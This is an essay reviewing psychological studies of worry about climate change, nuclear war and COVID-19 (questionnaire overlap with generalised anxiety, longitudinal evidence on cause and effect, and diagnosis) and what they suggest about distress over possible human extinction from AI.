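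*Differentiating environmental concern in the context of psychological adaption to climate change* reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with Boehnke's distinction. Helm, Pollitt and colleagues surveyed 342 American adults and separately measured concern for oneself, for other people, and for plants, animals and nature. Only people who were more concerned about nature felt stressed by environmental problems, and that stress was associated with symptoms of depression. Concern for oneself was not linked to this stress. If micro worry were always the harmful kind, we would expect the opposite.

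Helm and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Most participants didn't seem to think climate change would much affect their own or their family's lives. A micro worry can't do much harm if the person doesn't really believe they are in danger.

By contrast, *Youths' Wellbeing Between Future and Uncertainty Across Cultural Contexts* found higher well-being among young people who were very concerned about both war and climate change. It attributes this to the meanings that guided their commitment to themselves, others and the environment.

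The studies used different questionnaires and covered different ages and countries, so some disagreement is expected. Climate worry is probably weakly related to lower well-being in some groups, particularly adolescents and people who worry intensely for years. None of the studies suggests that most people who worry about the world are unwell.

### Worries about money during COVID-19

Personal worries can also differ from one another. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Socioeconomic inequality in mental well-being associated with COVID-19 containment measures*, telephoned 1,067 adults in Hong Kong in September and October 2020. They asked about four pandemic-related worries: infection, livelihood (such as losing a job or taking a pay cut), savings, and supplies such as face masks. They also asked about symptoms of anxiety and depression, and about deprivation, meaning being unable to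 afford what most people consider necessities.

Deprived people had more symptoms, and worry about livelihood accounted for a small part of the difference, about 8% by the study's estimates. Worries about livelihood and savings both helped to explain why deprived people had lower well-being, but worry about savings did not explain their symptoms. Deprived people were also more worried about infection, but that worry explained neither their symptoms nor their lower well-being.

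All four are mainly micro worries. The infection question covered participants and their families, so its object was much the same as that of the money questions. Boehnke expected the object to matter more than the domain, but in Hong Kong the domain clearly made a difference.

The likely reason is that the money problems were real. Many people in Hong Kong lost work because of the city's strict COVID-19 rules, but it had recorded only 12,223 cases by the end of September 2021, in a population of about 7.5 million. About half of the participants were worried about infection, and most of them were never infected.

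A person who has already lost work to AI is more like a Hong Kong waiter whose restaurant had closed. Extinction from AI is more like COVID-19 infection in Hong Kong, which many people worried about but hadn't experienced. This could be a reason to expect people who fear replacement to have more symptoms than people who fear extinction. But the comparison is loose, because most people survive COVID-19, unlike extinction.

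### When the world includes oneself

Micro and macro worries are harder to tell apart when a person couldn't escape the harm they fear for the world. One item in the Russian survey, "I worry about my country being involved in hostilities," presumably counts as a macro worry, but a mother with a son of fighting age may well have been thinking of him when she answered.

A single worry about AI can be both micro and macro. A woman who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years fears for herself and any children she might have, as well as for humanity. The same would be true of someone who expected a nuclear war next year. An eighty-year-old who expects extinction in 2100 has no reason to fear for himself, and if he has no young relatives, his worry is almost purely macro.

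So the reassuring findings about macro worry probably apply better to the eighty-year-old than to the woman. Saalwirth's participants could be gloomy about the world and still fairly hopeful about their own futures, which may be why their gloom did them little harm. Someone who is convinced that everyone will soon die can't consistently be hopeful about their own future.

People aren't always consistent, though. Many of us know that we will die but rarely think about it, and a researcher may sincerely predict that the world will end in 2035 and still pay into a pension. Most of the American participants in Helm's survey didn't feel personally threatened by global warming, even though they presumably knew that it affects the whole planet. Many people who expect extinction from AI may also worry about it mainly as something that will happen to the world rather than to themselves.

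None of the studies described here included questions about AI, so they don't show which of these is more common. The findings on hopelessness seem more likely to apply to AI, since they depend less on whether the danger is to oneself or to others. A person who thinks nothing can be done about AI is in much the same position as one who thinks nothing can be done about the climate.

Researchers could test this by asking people separately how much they worry about AI killing them or their families and how much they worry about it ending humanity, when they expect a catastrophe, and whether they think they can do anything useful. If the distress comes mainly from fear for oneself, people who expect a catastrophe in ten years should feel worse than people who are equally worried about humanity but expect it in a hundred. That result would be hard to interpret, though, because anxious people may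 also be quicker to believe that a catastrophe is only ten years away.

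## Can questionnaires tell it apart from generalised anxiety?

Questionnaires can partly tell distress about climate change apart from generalised anxiety. People who score high on one tend to score higher on the other, but in most studies the overlap is modest. It is too early to say the same of distress about extinction from AI, because the best-known questionnaires on "AI anxiety" mostly measure something else.

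The simplest way to test whether two conditions are distinct is to give the same people a questionnaire for each and calculate the correlation between the scores. If the correlation is close to 1, the two questionnaires probably measure the same thing.

Researchers can also use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If questions about climate distress and general anxiety form separate groups (called factors), the two may be different conditions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because questions with the same instructions also tend to group together.

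Psychologists also check whether each condition predicts something that the other doesn't. For example, distress about the climate might predict who goes on a climate march, even among people with equal levels of general anxiety.

### Two scales for eco-anxiety

Most of this research uses one of two scales. One is the Climate Anxiety Scale, which Clayton and Karazsia published in 2020. It has 13 items, which people originally rated from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always"). Eight are about thoughts and feelings, such as "I find myself crying because of climate change". The other five are about functional impairment, such as trouble finishing work because of concern about the climate.

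Mouguiama-Daouda, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *On the Measurement of Climate Change Anxiety*, point out that Clayton and Karazsia loosely based some items on a questionnaire about rumination, which means dwelling on one's distress and failings. In one item, people report whether they think, "why can't I handle climate change better?" People with depression ruminate a lot about many things, so these items may partly explain a link between the scale and depression.

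The Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale (2021) also has 13 items. People rate, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), how often in the past two weeks they were bothered by certain problems when thinking about climate change and other environmental damage. The items cover affective symptoms (feelings such as nervousness), rumination, behavioural symptoms such as "difficulty sleeping", and anxiety about one's own impact on the planet.

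The first two items of the Hogg scale, "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" and "Not being able to stop or control worrying", also appear in the GAD-7. According to Larionow, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Eco-Anxiety with the Polish Version*, their wording is identical to that of the GAD-2, a two-item screen for anxiety. The possible answers are also the same, and only the instructions differ, since the GAD-2 is about life in general.

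This builds some overlap into the scores. A man with GAD who feels on edge nearly every day, whatever he is thinking about, may well feel on edge when he thinks about the climate. He could score high for affective symptoms without caring much about the environment.

### Answering the same question twice

Larionow and colleagues gave the Hogg scale to 634 Polish adults, mostly young women, recruited on Facebook and Instagram. The participants also completed a four-item questionnaire made up of the GAD-2 and two questions about depression. They therefore answered the two GAD-2 questions twice, once about the environment and once about life in general.

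The respondents don't seem to have ignored the instructions. Their average answer to the two general anxiety items was 1.08 out of 3, compared with 0.47 for the affective items on the Hogg scale, though the comparison is rough because the Hogg average includes two further items. Factor analysis put the general anxiety and depression items in one group and the Hogg items in four others.

Larionow and colleagues conclude that eco-anxiety is separable from general distress. Their analysis supports separate groups of items, but it can't show how much the groups overlap, because the method forces them to be uncorrelated. The published table also omits weaker links between items and groups. "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" fitted its own group less well than any other Hogg item, as one would expect if people's general nervousness affected their answers.

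The correlations for each part of the scale are more informative.

| Part of the Hogg scale | Correlation with worry about climate change | Correlation with general anxiety | Correlation with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective symptoms | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Rumination | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Behavioural symptoms | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Anxiety about personal impact | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

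Rumination and anxiety about personal impact correlated mostly with worry about the climate. Behavioural symptoms correlated more with depression and general anxiety, and had almost no correlation with concern for the environment. Someone who sleeps badly may report it on a climate questionnaire even if something other than the climate is keeping them awake.

The answer depends on which part of eco-anxiety researchers measure. Repeated thoughts about the environment seem fairly distinct from general anxiety, which fits Verplanken and Roy's finding that habitual ecological worry had almost no correlation with pathological worry. Nervousness and lost sleep are much harder to tell apart from general anxiety.

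Larionow and colleagues also propose using the first two Hogg items as a screen, with a score of 3 or more out of 6 indicating "clinically significant" eco-anxiety. By this rule, 80 of their participants, or about 13%, had it. But the man with GAD would easily reach that score too. The proposal takes both its wording and its cut-off from the GAD-2, and nobody interviewed the 80 people to find out what, if anything, was wrong.

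### What a correlation of 0.34 means

The best summary of the link is *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions* (Rana, Morris and colleagues, 2026), which pooled studies of young adults, mostly university students. Eco-anxiety correlated at 0.34 with anxiety (33 studies, 14,692 people) and at 0.29 with depression (21 studies, 10,776 people).

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The square of 0.34 is about 0.12, so young adults' anxiety scores predict about 12% of the variation in their eco-anxiety scores. The other 88% would come from everything else, including their values, what they read, whether their town has flooded, and random error in the questionnaires.

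If both scores followed a bell curve, the 12% would mean that about 61% of people with above-average eco-anxiety also have above-average anxiety, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The two are linked, but one score is a poor guide to the other for any one person. The 12% is not the share of eco-anxious people who have GAD, and it does not mean that anxiety causes 12% of eco-anxiety.

Eco-anxiety overlaps with anxiety much less than depression does. Spitzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between anxiety and depression scores, which means they share 56% of their variation, and psychiatrists still treat GAD and depression as separate diagnoses.

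But 12% may be too low, because random error in questionnaires weakens correlations. In the Polish study, the correlation between affective symptoms and general anxiety was also 0.34. Correcting it for the two scales' unreliability would raise it to about 0.40, or 16% shared variation.

Rana and colleagues' estimate may also be too high. When a study used the Hogg scale, they took only the affective symptoms, because these seemed closest to the emotional side of eco-anxiety. These items include the GAD-2. The Polish results suggest that they would have found a weaker link if they had used rumination instead.

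The results also vary a lot between studies. Rana and colleagues estimate that the true correlation with anxiety in a new but similar population would probably lie between 0.06 and 0.57, from almost no link to a strong one. The result for depression is less secure. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, perhaps because nobody published them, and adjusting for this reduced the correlation from 0.29 to 0.18. The anxiety studies showed no clear sign of this problem.

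### Studies that found almost nothing, or a lot

Mouguiama-Daouda and colleagues tested a French version of the Climate Anxiety Scale on 305 people, who also filled in the GAD-7 and a 21-item depression questionnaire. Climate anxiety correlated at 0.02 with GAD-7 scores and 0.30 with depression scores. With a sample of that size, the true correlation with the GAD-7 is unlikely to be above about 0.12.

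This combination is odd, because anxiety and depression usually rise together. It also differs from the results of a German study that used nearly the same climate items and found correlations of 0.25 with anxiety and 0.21 with depression. Mouguiama-Daouda and colleagues offer two reasonable explanations. The items originated in a rumination questionnaire, which may explain the link with depression. The GAD-7 covers only generalised anxiety, so a measure of trait anxiety might have given a different result.

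One French sample is too little to show that the two are unrelated, and an Italian study suggests they are related. Mosca, Luciani and colleagues (2025), in *Eco-Anxiety and Mental Health*, surveyed 1,051 people online and found a correlation of 0.57 between the Hogg scale and general distress, or about 32% shared variation. Their 53-item distress measure covered depression, hostility, bodily complaints and other symptoms, so the correlation is not with generalised anxiety specifically.

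The choice of items mattered in Italy too. Affective symptoms correlated with distress at 0.59, and rumination at only 0.27. The participants were volunteers, so people who were struggling may be overrepresented. The total Hogg score also correlates at only 0.11 with symptoms that can precede psychosis, although each of its four parts correlates with them at 0.32 or more, which is impossible unless the two published tables score the symptoms differently.

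### Eco-anxiety and neuroticism

*Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety* (Hempel, Geiger and Betsch, 2025) used a better sample, 1,003 German adults who matched the population in age, gender and region. The study compared both climate scales with neuroticism, a lasting tendency to feel negative emotions and cope badly with stress. Neuroticism is close to trait anxiety, and scores on it usually correlate strongly with self-reported anxiety and depression.

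After correction for random error, the two climate scales correlated at 0.83, which means they shared 69% of their variation. Hempel and colleagues conclude that "climate anxiety" and "eco-anxiety" are two names for the same thing. It correlated at only 0.36 with neuroticism, a person's general tendency to feel bad, or about 13% shared variation. One would expect this pattern if eco-anxiety were real and mostly distinct from neuroticism.

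Climate anxiety was also strongly associated with political participation, such as signing petitions for climate protection. This is preliminary evidence that it predicts something general anxiety doesn't, but the main analysis didn't adjust for neuroticism. Climate anxiety had no clear link with support for climate policies or with low-emission behaviour.

These results have two limitations. Hempel and colleagues measured neuroticism rather than GAD, and most participants scored near the bottom of both climate scales, which can make correlations look weaker than they are. Hempel and colleagues note that researchers have tested these scales only on the general population, where few people have severe symptoms. The link with anxiety could be stronger among people distressed enough to see a therapist.

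### What the AI scales measure

The most widely used questionnaire in this area seems to be the AI Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in 2019. It has 21 items, which people rate from 1 to 7, so totals run from 21 to 147. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* gives the number of items in each part, and *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives examples.

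| Part of the AI Anxiety Scale | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" |
| Job replacement | 6 | Fear that AI will replace someone's job |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Fear that AI may make people dependent |
| AI configuration | 3 | "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary" |

None of these examples is about extinction. Another item is about AI making people "even lazier", and it had the highest average of the items that *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) reports from school students. The scale comes closest to loss of control in the part on sociotechnical blindness. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of oncology nurses, describes this part as covering misconceptions about AI acting autonomously or malfunctioning. Many people who fear extinction would object to the word "misconceptions".

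A woman who lies awake because she thinks AI will kill everyone might still use chatbots happily, feel secure in her job and not mind humanoid robots. If she gave the highest answer to all four items on sociotechnical blindness and the lowest to everything else, she would score 45. A retired man who dreads learning to use AI, but doesn't think it will hurt anybody, could score 69.

*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 70 in Germany. Scores were highest among groups that included older and retired people. In YouGov's poll on the likely causes of extinction, by contrast, younger adults were more likely than older ones to pick AI. This contrast suggests that the scale mostly measures unease with a new technology, although people can pick AI as a likely cause without being distressed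 by it.

Hajek and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.34 between AI anxiety and symptoms of anxiety, the same as the pooled figure for eco-anxiety. That correlation mainly reflects nervousness about using AI or being replaced by it, so it is not good evidence about fear of extinction. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese undergraduates who knew more about AI scored lower on the AI anxiety scale. There is no reason to expect people who know more about AI to be less distressed about extinction, since that distress also troubles people who build AI.

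The Threats of AI Scale is even further from the subject. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, asked 891 Germans how threatening they found AI that detects, predicts, recommends or decides something. The researchers filled in blanks in the 12 items to make them about loans, hiring or medicine. One item was about AI that recommends a medical treatment. People rated the threat from AI that detects diseases at about 1.8 out of 5, and the threat from AI that decides whom to hire at about 4.4.

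A researcher could fill the blanks with something more catastrophic, but the answers would still measure how threatening people think AI is. Kieslich and colleagues argue that people can see a threat without being afraid, for instance if they think they can cope with it. They measured fear separately by asking people how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt.

### Newer scales

Some newer work is less relevant than it sounds. *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It* (2025) distinguishes a form of AI anxiety called "annihilation anxiety", but the term refers to losing human identity and autonomy. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) presents a 13-item prototype with questions about competence, jobs, stress, privacy and the possibility that AI might become conscious, but it has no section on extinction.

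The most promising candidate is *The AI Stress and Anxiety Scale (AISAS)*, tested on two representative British samples of just over 300 people each. One of its four factors is "existential/consciousness-related concerns". That label covers at least two worries, since a person can be disturbed by the idea of a conscious machine without expecting it to kill anyone. A combined score wouldn't show which worry a person had.

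### What a sound scale would have to keep apart

A good scale for distress about extinction from AI would first have to separate belief from feeling. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% but sleeps soundly should get a low distress score. The scale would also have to separate feeling from functional impairment, as Hempel and colleagues recommend for climate anxiety, because a person can feel awful and still do their job.

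Each question would have to name the feared outcome, because "I am anxious about AI" could refer to extinction, unemployment or having to learn new software. Asking about micro and macro worry separately would also help. Guilt, grief and hopelessness need their own questions, since someone can feel all three without being nervous.

The hardest part of measuring this distress is telling it apart from GAD. The scale shouldn't reuse the GAD-2 items, and participants should also fill in the GAD-7. But some overlap is unavoidable, because fear of extinction can make people tense and keep them awake. If researchers removed every symptom that also occurs in GAD, they would miss the people who were suffering most.

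Researchers would also need to test the scale on people who are likely to score high. They could give it to AI safety workers, patients with GAD and members of the public. If the distress is distinct, many safety workers should score high on the AI scale and low on the GAD-7, while many patients should show the reverse. Alarming news about AI should also change people's scores on the AI scale even when their GAD-7 scores stay the same.

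If the woman who lies awake scored high for distress about AI and low on the GAD-7, that would suggest she probably doesn't have GAD. If she scored high on both, she might have GAD, with AI as her latest worry, or her fear of AI might have made her anxious about everything else. Two questionnaires filled in on the same day couldn't show which.

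## Does fear of catastrophe lead to mental illness, or the other way round?

Finnish teenagers who feared nuclear war at least once a week in the winter of 1990–91 were more likely than their classmates to have poor mental health in 1995. The fear may have harmed them, or they may have been anxious people to begin with. Research on this question, mostly about nuclear war and climate change, suggests that anxious people are more prone to fear a catastrophe, and that worrying about one does little harm on average.

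### Four explanations

The woman who lies awake worrying about AI might score 14 on the GAD-7, well above the usual cut-off for probable anxiety.

Her fear could have caused her symptoms. She read about AI, got frightened and began sleeping badly, and after some months she was tense all day. If fear usually causes the symptoms, people who become afraid should get worse afterwards, even if they were calm before. They should also tend to recover if the danger passes.

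The anxiety could also come before the fear of catastrophe. Someone might have worried about exams at school, then about their health, and now about AI. If so, people's anxiety today should predict fairly well who will fear the next catastrophe. Removing the danger wouldn't help these people much.

A third factor could cause both the fear and the symptoms. For example, reading bad news for four hours a day might make someone frightened about AI and also miserable in general. Fear and symptoms would then be correlated in the population, but among people who read the same amount of news, the more frightened ones would be no more unwell.

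The effect could also run both ways. An anxious person notices threats and thinks about them at night, and the lost sleep makes her more anxious. Fear of catastrophe and mental illness would then each predict a later increase in the other.

All four explanations predict that frightened people will have more symptoms than others on any given day, so a study that surveys people only once can't distinguish between them. Most research on climate distress has this limitation. A 2026 review, *Association between climate change awareness-related psychological distress and mental health*, included 64 studies of the general population, 61 of which surveyed people only once.

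### Nuclear fear in the Cold War

In 1975, 7.5% of American high school seniors said they often worried about nuclear war. By 1980 the share was about four times as high, according to *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* (Riad, Drobov and colleagues, 2023). In a 1982 study of more than 900 Americans aged 12 to 19, 31.9% were very worried about nuclear war.

Trait anxiety can't explain a fourfold rise, because the temperament of a country's teenagers doesn't change that much in five years. Riad and colleagues link the rise to international crises such as the taking of American hostages in Iran. Temperament could still affect which teenagers become frightened by bad news.

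Psychologists disagreed about whether fear of nuclear war was a sign of poor mental health. Several surveys found more psychological distress among adolescents who had this fear. Other psychologists, such as Barbara Tizard, argued that worry about nuclear war was associated with good mental health. A well-adjusted teenager might worry about missiles because she follows the news and cares about other people. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had taken a similar view in the 1960s, when she urged people to direct their fear towards the need for peace.

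Both sides could be right about different teenagers. In a 1997 study of university students, Boehnke and Schwartz found that those who feared war more had higher trait anxiety but did not have worse mental health overall. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, cite this result as one of the few on the subject. Like the other studies in the dispute, the 1997 study couldn't show whether the fear or the anxiety came first.

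### The Finnish study

The best evidence on fear of nuclear war is from Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004), in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*. They surveyed 1,518 pupils at ten Finnish high schools between 4 December 1990 and 16 January 1991, the day before the Gulf War broke out. The pupils, who were 17 on average, reported how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks and answered questions about trait anxiety, low mood, self-esteem, bodily symptoms and recent life events.

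Just under half agreed to take part in a follow-up, and 92% of those returned a second questionnaire in 1995. It included the 36-item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ), which covers recent strain, low mood, sleeplessness and loss of confidence. Poikolainen and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as a common mental disorder, but the GHQ is a screening test like the GAD-7, so a high score indicates only a probable case. They excluded 23 people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier and two who hadn't answered the GHQ properly, which left 626 people, 400 of them women.

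| Answer in 1990–91 | People | High GHQ score in 1995 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never feared nuclear war | 262 | 63 | 24% |
| Feared it less than once a week | 223 | 72 | 32% |
| Feared it once a week or more | 141 | 59 | 42% |
| Low trait anxiety | 193 | 26 | 13% |
| Medium trait anxiety | 290 | 95 | 33% |
| High trait anxiety | 143 | 73 | 51% |

Of the teenagers who had feared nuclear war weekly, 42% had a high score, compared with 24% of those who had never feared it. This made them about 1.7 times as likely to have a high score. The odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the percentages, was 2.27 before any adjustment. When Poikolainen and colleagues adjusted for trait anxiety and for "immature" ways of coping, such as denial and acting out, it fell to 2.01 (2.05 in the paper's abstract). The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.2.

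Trait anxiety was a much stronger predictor. After adjustment, the most anxious group had 4.48 times the least anxious group's odds of a high score. The most anxious group was almost exactly the same size as the group who feared nuclear war weekly, so it wasn't simply a more extreme part of the sample.

The title of Poikolainen and colleagues' paper says that fear "increases the risk", but in their conclusion they accept that fear may only be a sign of some underlying vulnerability. The biggest problem is that nobody took the GHQ in 1990. Some of the frightened teenagers may already have been unwell, so their fear may not have come before their illness. Leaving out the 23 people who had used mental health services helps only a little, because many anxious or depressed teenagers never see a professional. Adjusting for trait anxiety helps more, but a questionnaire measures it imperfectly, so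 some of the effect of trait anxiety could still look like an effect of fear.

The GHQ asks about recent changes, so Poikolainen and colleagues treat high scores in 1995 as new problems. But a high score could also reflect a recurrence, since someone can have a bad spell at 16, recover, and have another at 21.

The history also fits a lasting vulnerability better than it fits illness caused by fear of war. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so Finns had much less reason to fear nuclear war in 1995. If that fear had been making these teenagers ill, many of them should have recovered by then. People who are often afraid at 16 may learn to worry and keep the habit after the threat has passed, but the study doesn't report whether anyone was still afraid in 1995.

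Poikolainen and colleagues argue that other causes probably don't explain the link, since adjusting for the ones they measured changed the odds ratio so little. But this is evidence only against causes similar to those. They didn't measure how much news the teenagers followed, even though earlier research had found that Finnish adolescents learned about nuclear war mainly from the mass media.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

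Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and three days later Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on high alert. Hajek and colleagues surveyed 3,091 German adults between 15 and 21 March. Participants rated from 0 to 4 how worried they were about the outbreak of a nuclear war, and filled in the GAD-7 for anxiety and the PHQ-9 for depression.

Each extra point of worry about nuclear war was associated with 1.54 times the odds of probable anxiety and 1.22 times the odds of probable depression. The figures are adjusted for age, education, health and other characteristics, but not for trait anxiety. Adjusting for anxiety about the coronavirus reduced them slightly, to 1.47 and 1.14. This suggests that the link isn't just due to some people being more anxious in general, though coronavirus anxiety is a poor measure of trait anxiety.

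Three weeks into the invasion, fear of the war alone could also raise a person's GAD-7 score, because one item is about feeling afraid that something awful might happen.

Many Germans without probable anxiety were worried too. As a group, they averaged 2.3 out of 4, compared with 2.9 for people with probable anxiety. The share with probable anxiety had risen only from 13.4% in a similar survey in late summer 2021 to 16.0%. If fear of war often made healthy people ill, the share would probably have risen more, although three weeks is a short time and the pandemic was also changing. Hajek and colleagues acknowledge that anxiety and depression may have made people more afraid of war.

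Riad and colleagues surveyed 591 university students in the Czech Republic in March and April 2022, and 42% agreed that they often felt depressed at the possibility of a nuclear war. Students who totally agreed averaged 13.2 on the GAD-7 anxiety scale, compared with 4.7 for those who totally disagreed. But the researchers recruited through social media and student organisations, and 36% of all respondents scored 10 or more, so anxious students may well have been keener to take part.

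In the Czech study, students who checked for news of the war every couple of hours averaged 11.0 on the GAD-7, compared with 6.5 for students who didn't follow it. They were also about twice as likely to feel depressed about nuclear war (57% against 27%). But following the news was no longer linked to feeling depressed about nuclear war after Riad and colleagues adjusted for anxiety, depression, precautions such as stockpiling food, and general concern about the war.

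The news may still have had an effect. If reading it made students concerned about the war, and this concern made them depressed about nuclear weapons, comparing equally concerned students would hide the effect. If they read the news because they were already concerned, the reading may have done no harm. The survey results would look the same in both cases. Researchers could test whether reading the news has an effect by asking a random half of the students to check it only once a day for a month.

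### Worry about climate change over time

More researchers have followed people who worry about climate change. *Association of youth climate change worry with present and past mental health* (Vergunst, Prentice and colleagues, 2024) used data on 1,325 people in Quebec whose anxiety was measured at 15 and 17 and who were asked about climate change at 23. The more anxious adolescents were more likely to be extremely worried about the climate six years later (relative risk ratio 1.51, which can be read much like an odds ratio). Aggressive and defiant adolescents were less likely to be (0.51).

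This is good evidence that temperament affects who worries, though some of the anxious teenagers may already have been worried about the climate at 15. It doesn't show that worry is harmless, because people who were worried at 23 had more symptoms of anxiety, depression and self-harm at that age, even after adjustment for their symptoms as adolescents. *Association of youth climate worry with current and past mental health symptoms* (2023), an earlier conference abstract by Vergunst and colleagues on the same people, described the link as "largely explained by prior mental health". The later paper suggests that earlier symptoms explain only part of the link.

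Researchers have also looked for an effect of worry on later mental health, and it seems to be small or absent. In a study of 13,453 New Zealanders, McBride, Hammond and colleagues (2021) found a slight rise in distress over a single year among people concerned about the climate. They had expected the harm to be greater for younger adults, but found no sign of this.

Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith (2025), in *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?*, found even less. They used data from a study that has followed people born around Bristol in the early 1990s. At about age 30, participants reported how concerned they were about climate change, and a year or two later they filled in questionnaires on anxiety, depression and well-being. The researchers had measures of earlier mental health, which the Finnish study lacked, and they published their analysis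 plan before seeing the mental health data.

People who were very concerned about the climate averaged 6.0 on the GAD-7, compared with 5.4 for those who were somewhat concerned and 5.8 for those who were barely or not at all concerned. After adjustment for earlier mental health, personality, income and other characteristics, the groups barely differed in anxiety, depression or well-being. Taking action on the climate, or believing that such action helps, made no clear difference either.

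The study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 points or more on the GAD-7, so a smaller effect is possible. Only about 420 of the 5,146 participants had complete data, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. They also measured concern about the climate, not anxiety about it. Since 40% of participants were "very concerned", most of that group must have been ordinary people who think climate change is bad, and a few who can't sleep because of it could easily go unnoticed in the group's average.

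Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio (2026), in *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress*, looked for effects in both directions using answers from 34,318 people in the UK, collected in 2012–2014 and again about six years later. They found links both ways, but all were tiny. Beliefs about climate change explained less than 0.1% of the variation in each later symptom of distress, and symptoms explained 0.1% to 0.5% of the variation in later beliefs.

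The strongest link was between feeling worthless and agreeing, six years later, that climate change is beyond control and it is too late to do anything. Low mood may make people hopeless about the climate as well as about themselves, which could partly explain why people who are hopeless about the climate have lower well-being. Helminen and colleagues couldn't separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, so a trait such as neuroticism could have caused both. Their climate questions were also about beliefs, and someone can think the climate is doomed without being upset about it.

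Sciberras and Fernando (2022) found that Australian adolescents whose climate worry stayed high ended up with more symptoms of depression than those with moderate worry. But the 24% who became more worried as they grew up were no more depressed than the moderate group. If worry itself were harmful, their mental health should have suffered too, unless the harm takes years to appear. Both of the more worried groups paid more attention to news and politics, so following the news doesn't seem to be enough to make adolescents depressed.

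Sciberras and Fernando compared symptoms of depression only at the end of their study, so the children who were always worried may have been unhappy from the start. The old dispute about nuclear fear has returned, this time about climate worry. *Climate change worry among adolescents* (2021), a commentary on their study, argues that researchers should stop dividing climate worry into constructive and unconstructive kinds and look at how young people cope with it.

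### Fear of COVID-19

Fear of COVID-19 changed quickly, so researchers could check whether people's symptoms changed with it. In *COVID-19 Worries and Insomnia*, a follow-up study, people who became more worried about catching the virus or dying from it also tended to develop worse insomnia. In *COVID-19-Related Risk, Resilience, and Mental Health Among Mexican American Mothers*, which followed 133 mothers over the first year of the pandemic, changes in fear of contamination went with changes in anxiety, but this association was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The only association that remained significant was between depression and how much the pandemic had affected the mothers' lives.

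A fixed trait can't fully explain why fear and symptoms rise and fall together in the same person. Something that changes must also be involved. It could be the fear itself, or events that affect both fear and symptoms. For example, a woman whose brother is in hospital with COVID-19 will be more afraid of the virus and sleep badly.

### Who is most at risk

None of these studies covers AI. Anxious people are probably more likely to fear a catastrophe from AI too, because studies have found this pattern with threats as different as war and climate change. We can be less confident that fear of AI does little harm. Probably few of the people near Bristol who were very concerned about climate change expected it to kill them within ten years, but some people do expect AI to kill them that soon.

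People with high trait anxiety are probably at the greatest risk. Poikolainen and colleagues found no sign that the odds ratio for fear of nuclear war was different in anxious teenagers, but the same odds ratio adds more cases in a group that already has many. Suppose that, without the fear, 12% of calm teenagers and 45% of anxious ones would have a high GHQ score in five years. If weekly fear really doubled the odds, those figures would rise to about 21% and 62%, which is 9 extra cases per hundred calm teenagers and 17 per hundred anxious ones.

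How often and how long people are afraid seems to matter more than whether they are afraid at all. Finnish teenagers who feared nuclear war less than once a week had no clear increase in risk after adjustment. In Australia, only worry that stayed high for years was associated with depression. Even so, 58% of the Finns who feared nuclear war every week did not have a high score in 1995.

In Finland, girls were twice as likely as boys to fear nuclear war weekly (27.5% against 13.7%), and more of them had high GHQ scores later. But sex made no clear difference after Poikolainen and colleagues adjusted for trait anxiety and the other characteristics they measured. Anxious boys may therefore be at as much risk as equally anxious girls.

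People who feel able to change things may not be protected from distress, either. Helminen and colleagues found that climate beliefs predicted more distress mainly among people who thought citizens could influence the government, although they had expected the link to be strongest among people who felt politically powerless. The effects were very small, but they are a reason to be careful about assuming that someone who works on AI safety is coping well because they believe their work can help.

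## When is it a disorder, and which one?

Being right or wrong about the danger from AI does not determine whether a person has an anxiety disorder. This makes generalised anxiety disorder (GAD) hard to diagnose, because the American diagnostic manual requires worry that is out of proportion to how likely or how bad the feared event is. Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe from AI is, and it could be about as bad as any event can be.

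Martin and Joan are invented examples. Martin thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years. He thinks about it for several hours a day and can't stop when he tries. He also worries about his mortgage, his heart and his daughter's exams, and for the past year he has been tense, tired and irritable. Joan puts the chance at 50%. She is sad about it and gives money to a group that campaigns for regulation, but she sleeps well and enjoys her work.

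Martin probably has GAD and Joan almost certainly doesn't, although the danger she believes in is fifty times greater. A clinician who considered only whether their worry was in proportion to the danger would struggle to reach that conclusion.

To decide whether Martin's worry is excessive, the clinician has to compare it with some estimate of the danger. If the clinician uses Martin's estimate, then anyone, including a man who is certain that his neighbours are poisoning him, can justify any amount of worry by believing in a big enough threat. If the clinician uses their own estimate, the diagnosis depends on what they think about AI. Given the same symptoms, a clinician who puts the risk near zero would call Martin's worry excessive, and one who puts it at 20% might call it reasonable. Experts' estimates don't help much because experts disagree. In one survey, roughly 40% of AI researchers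 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

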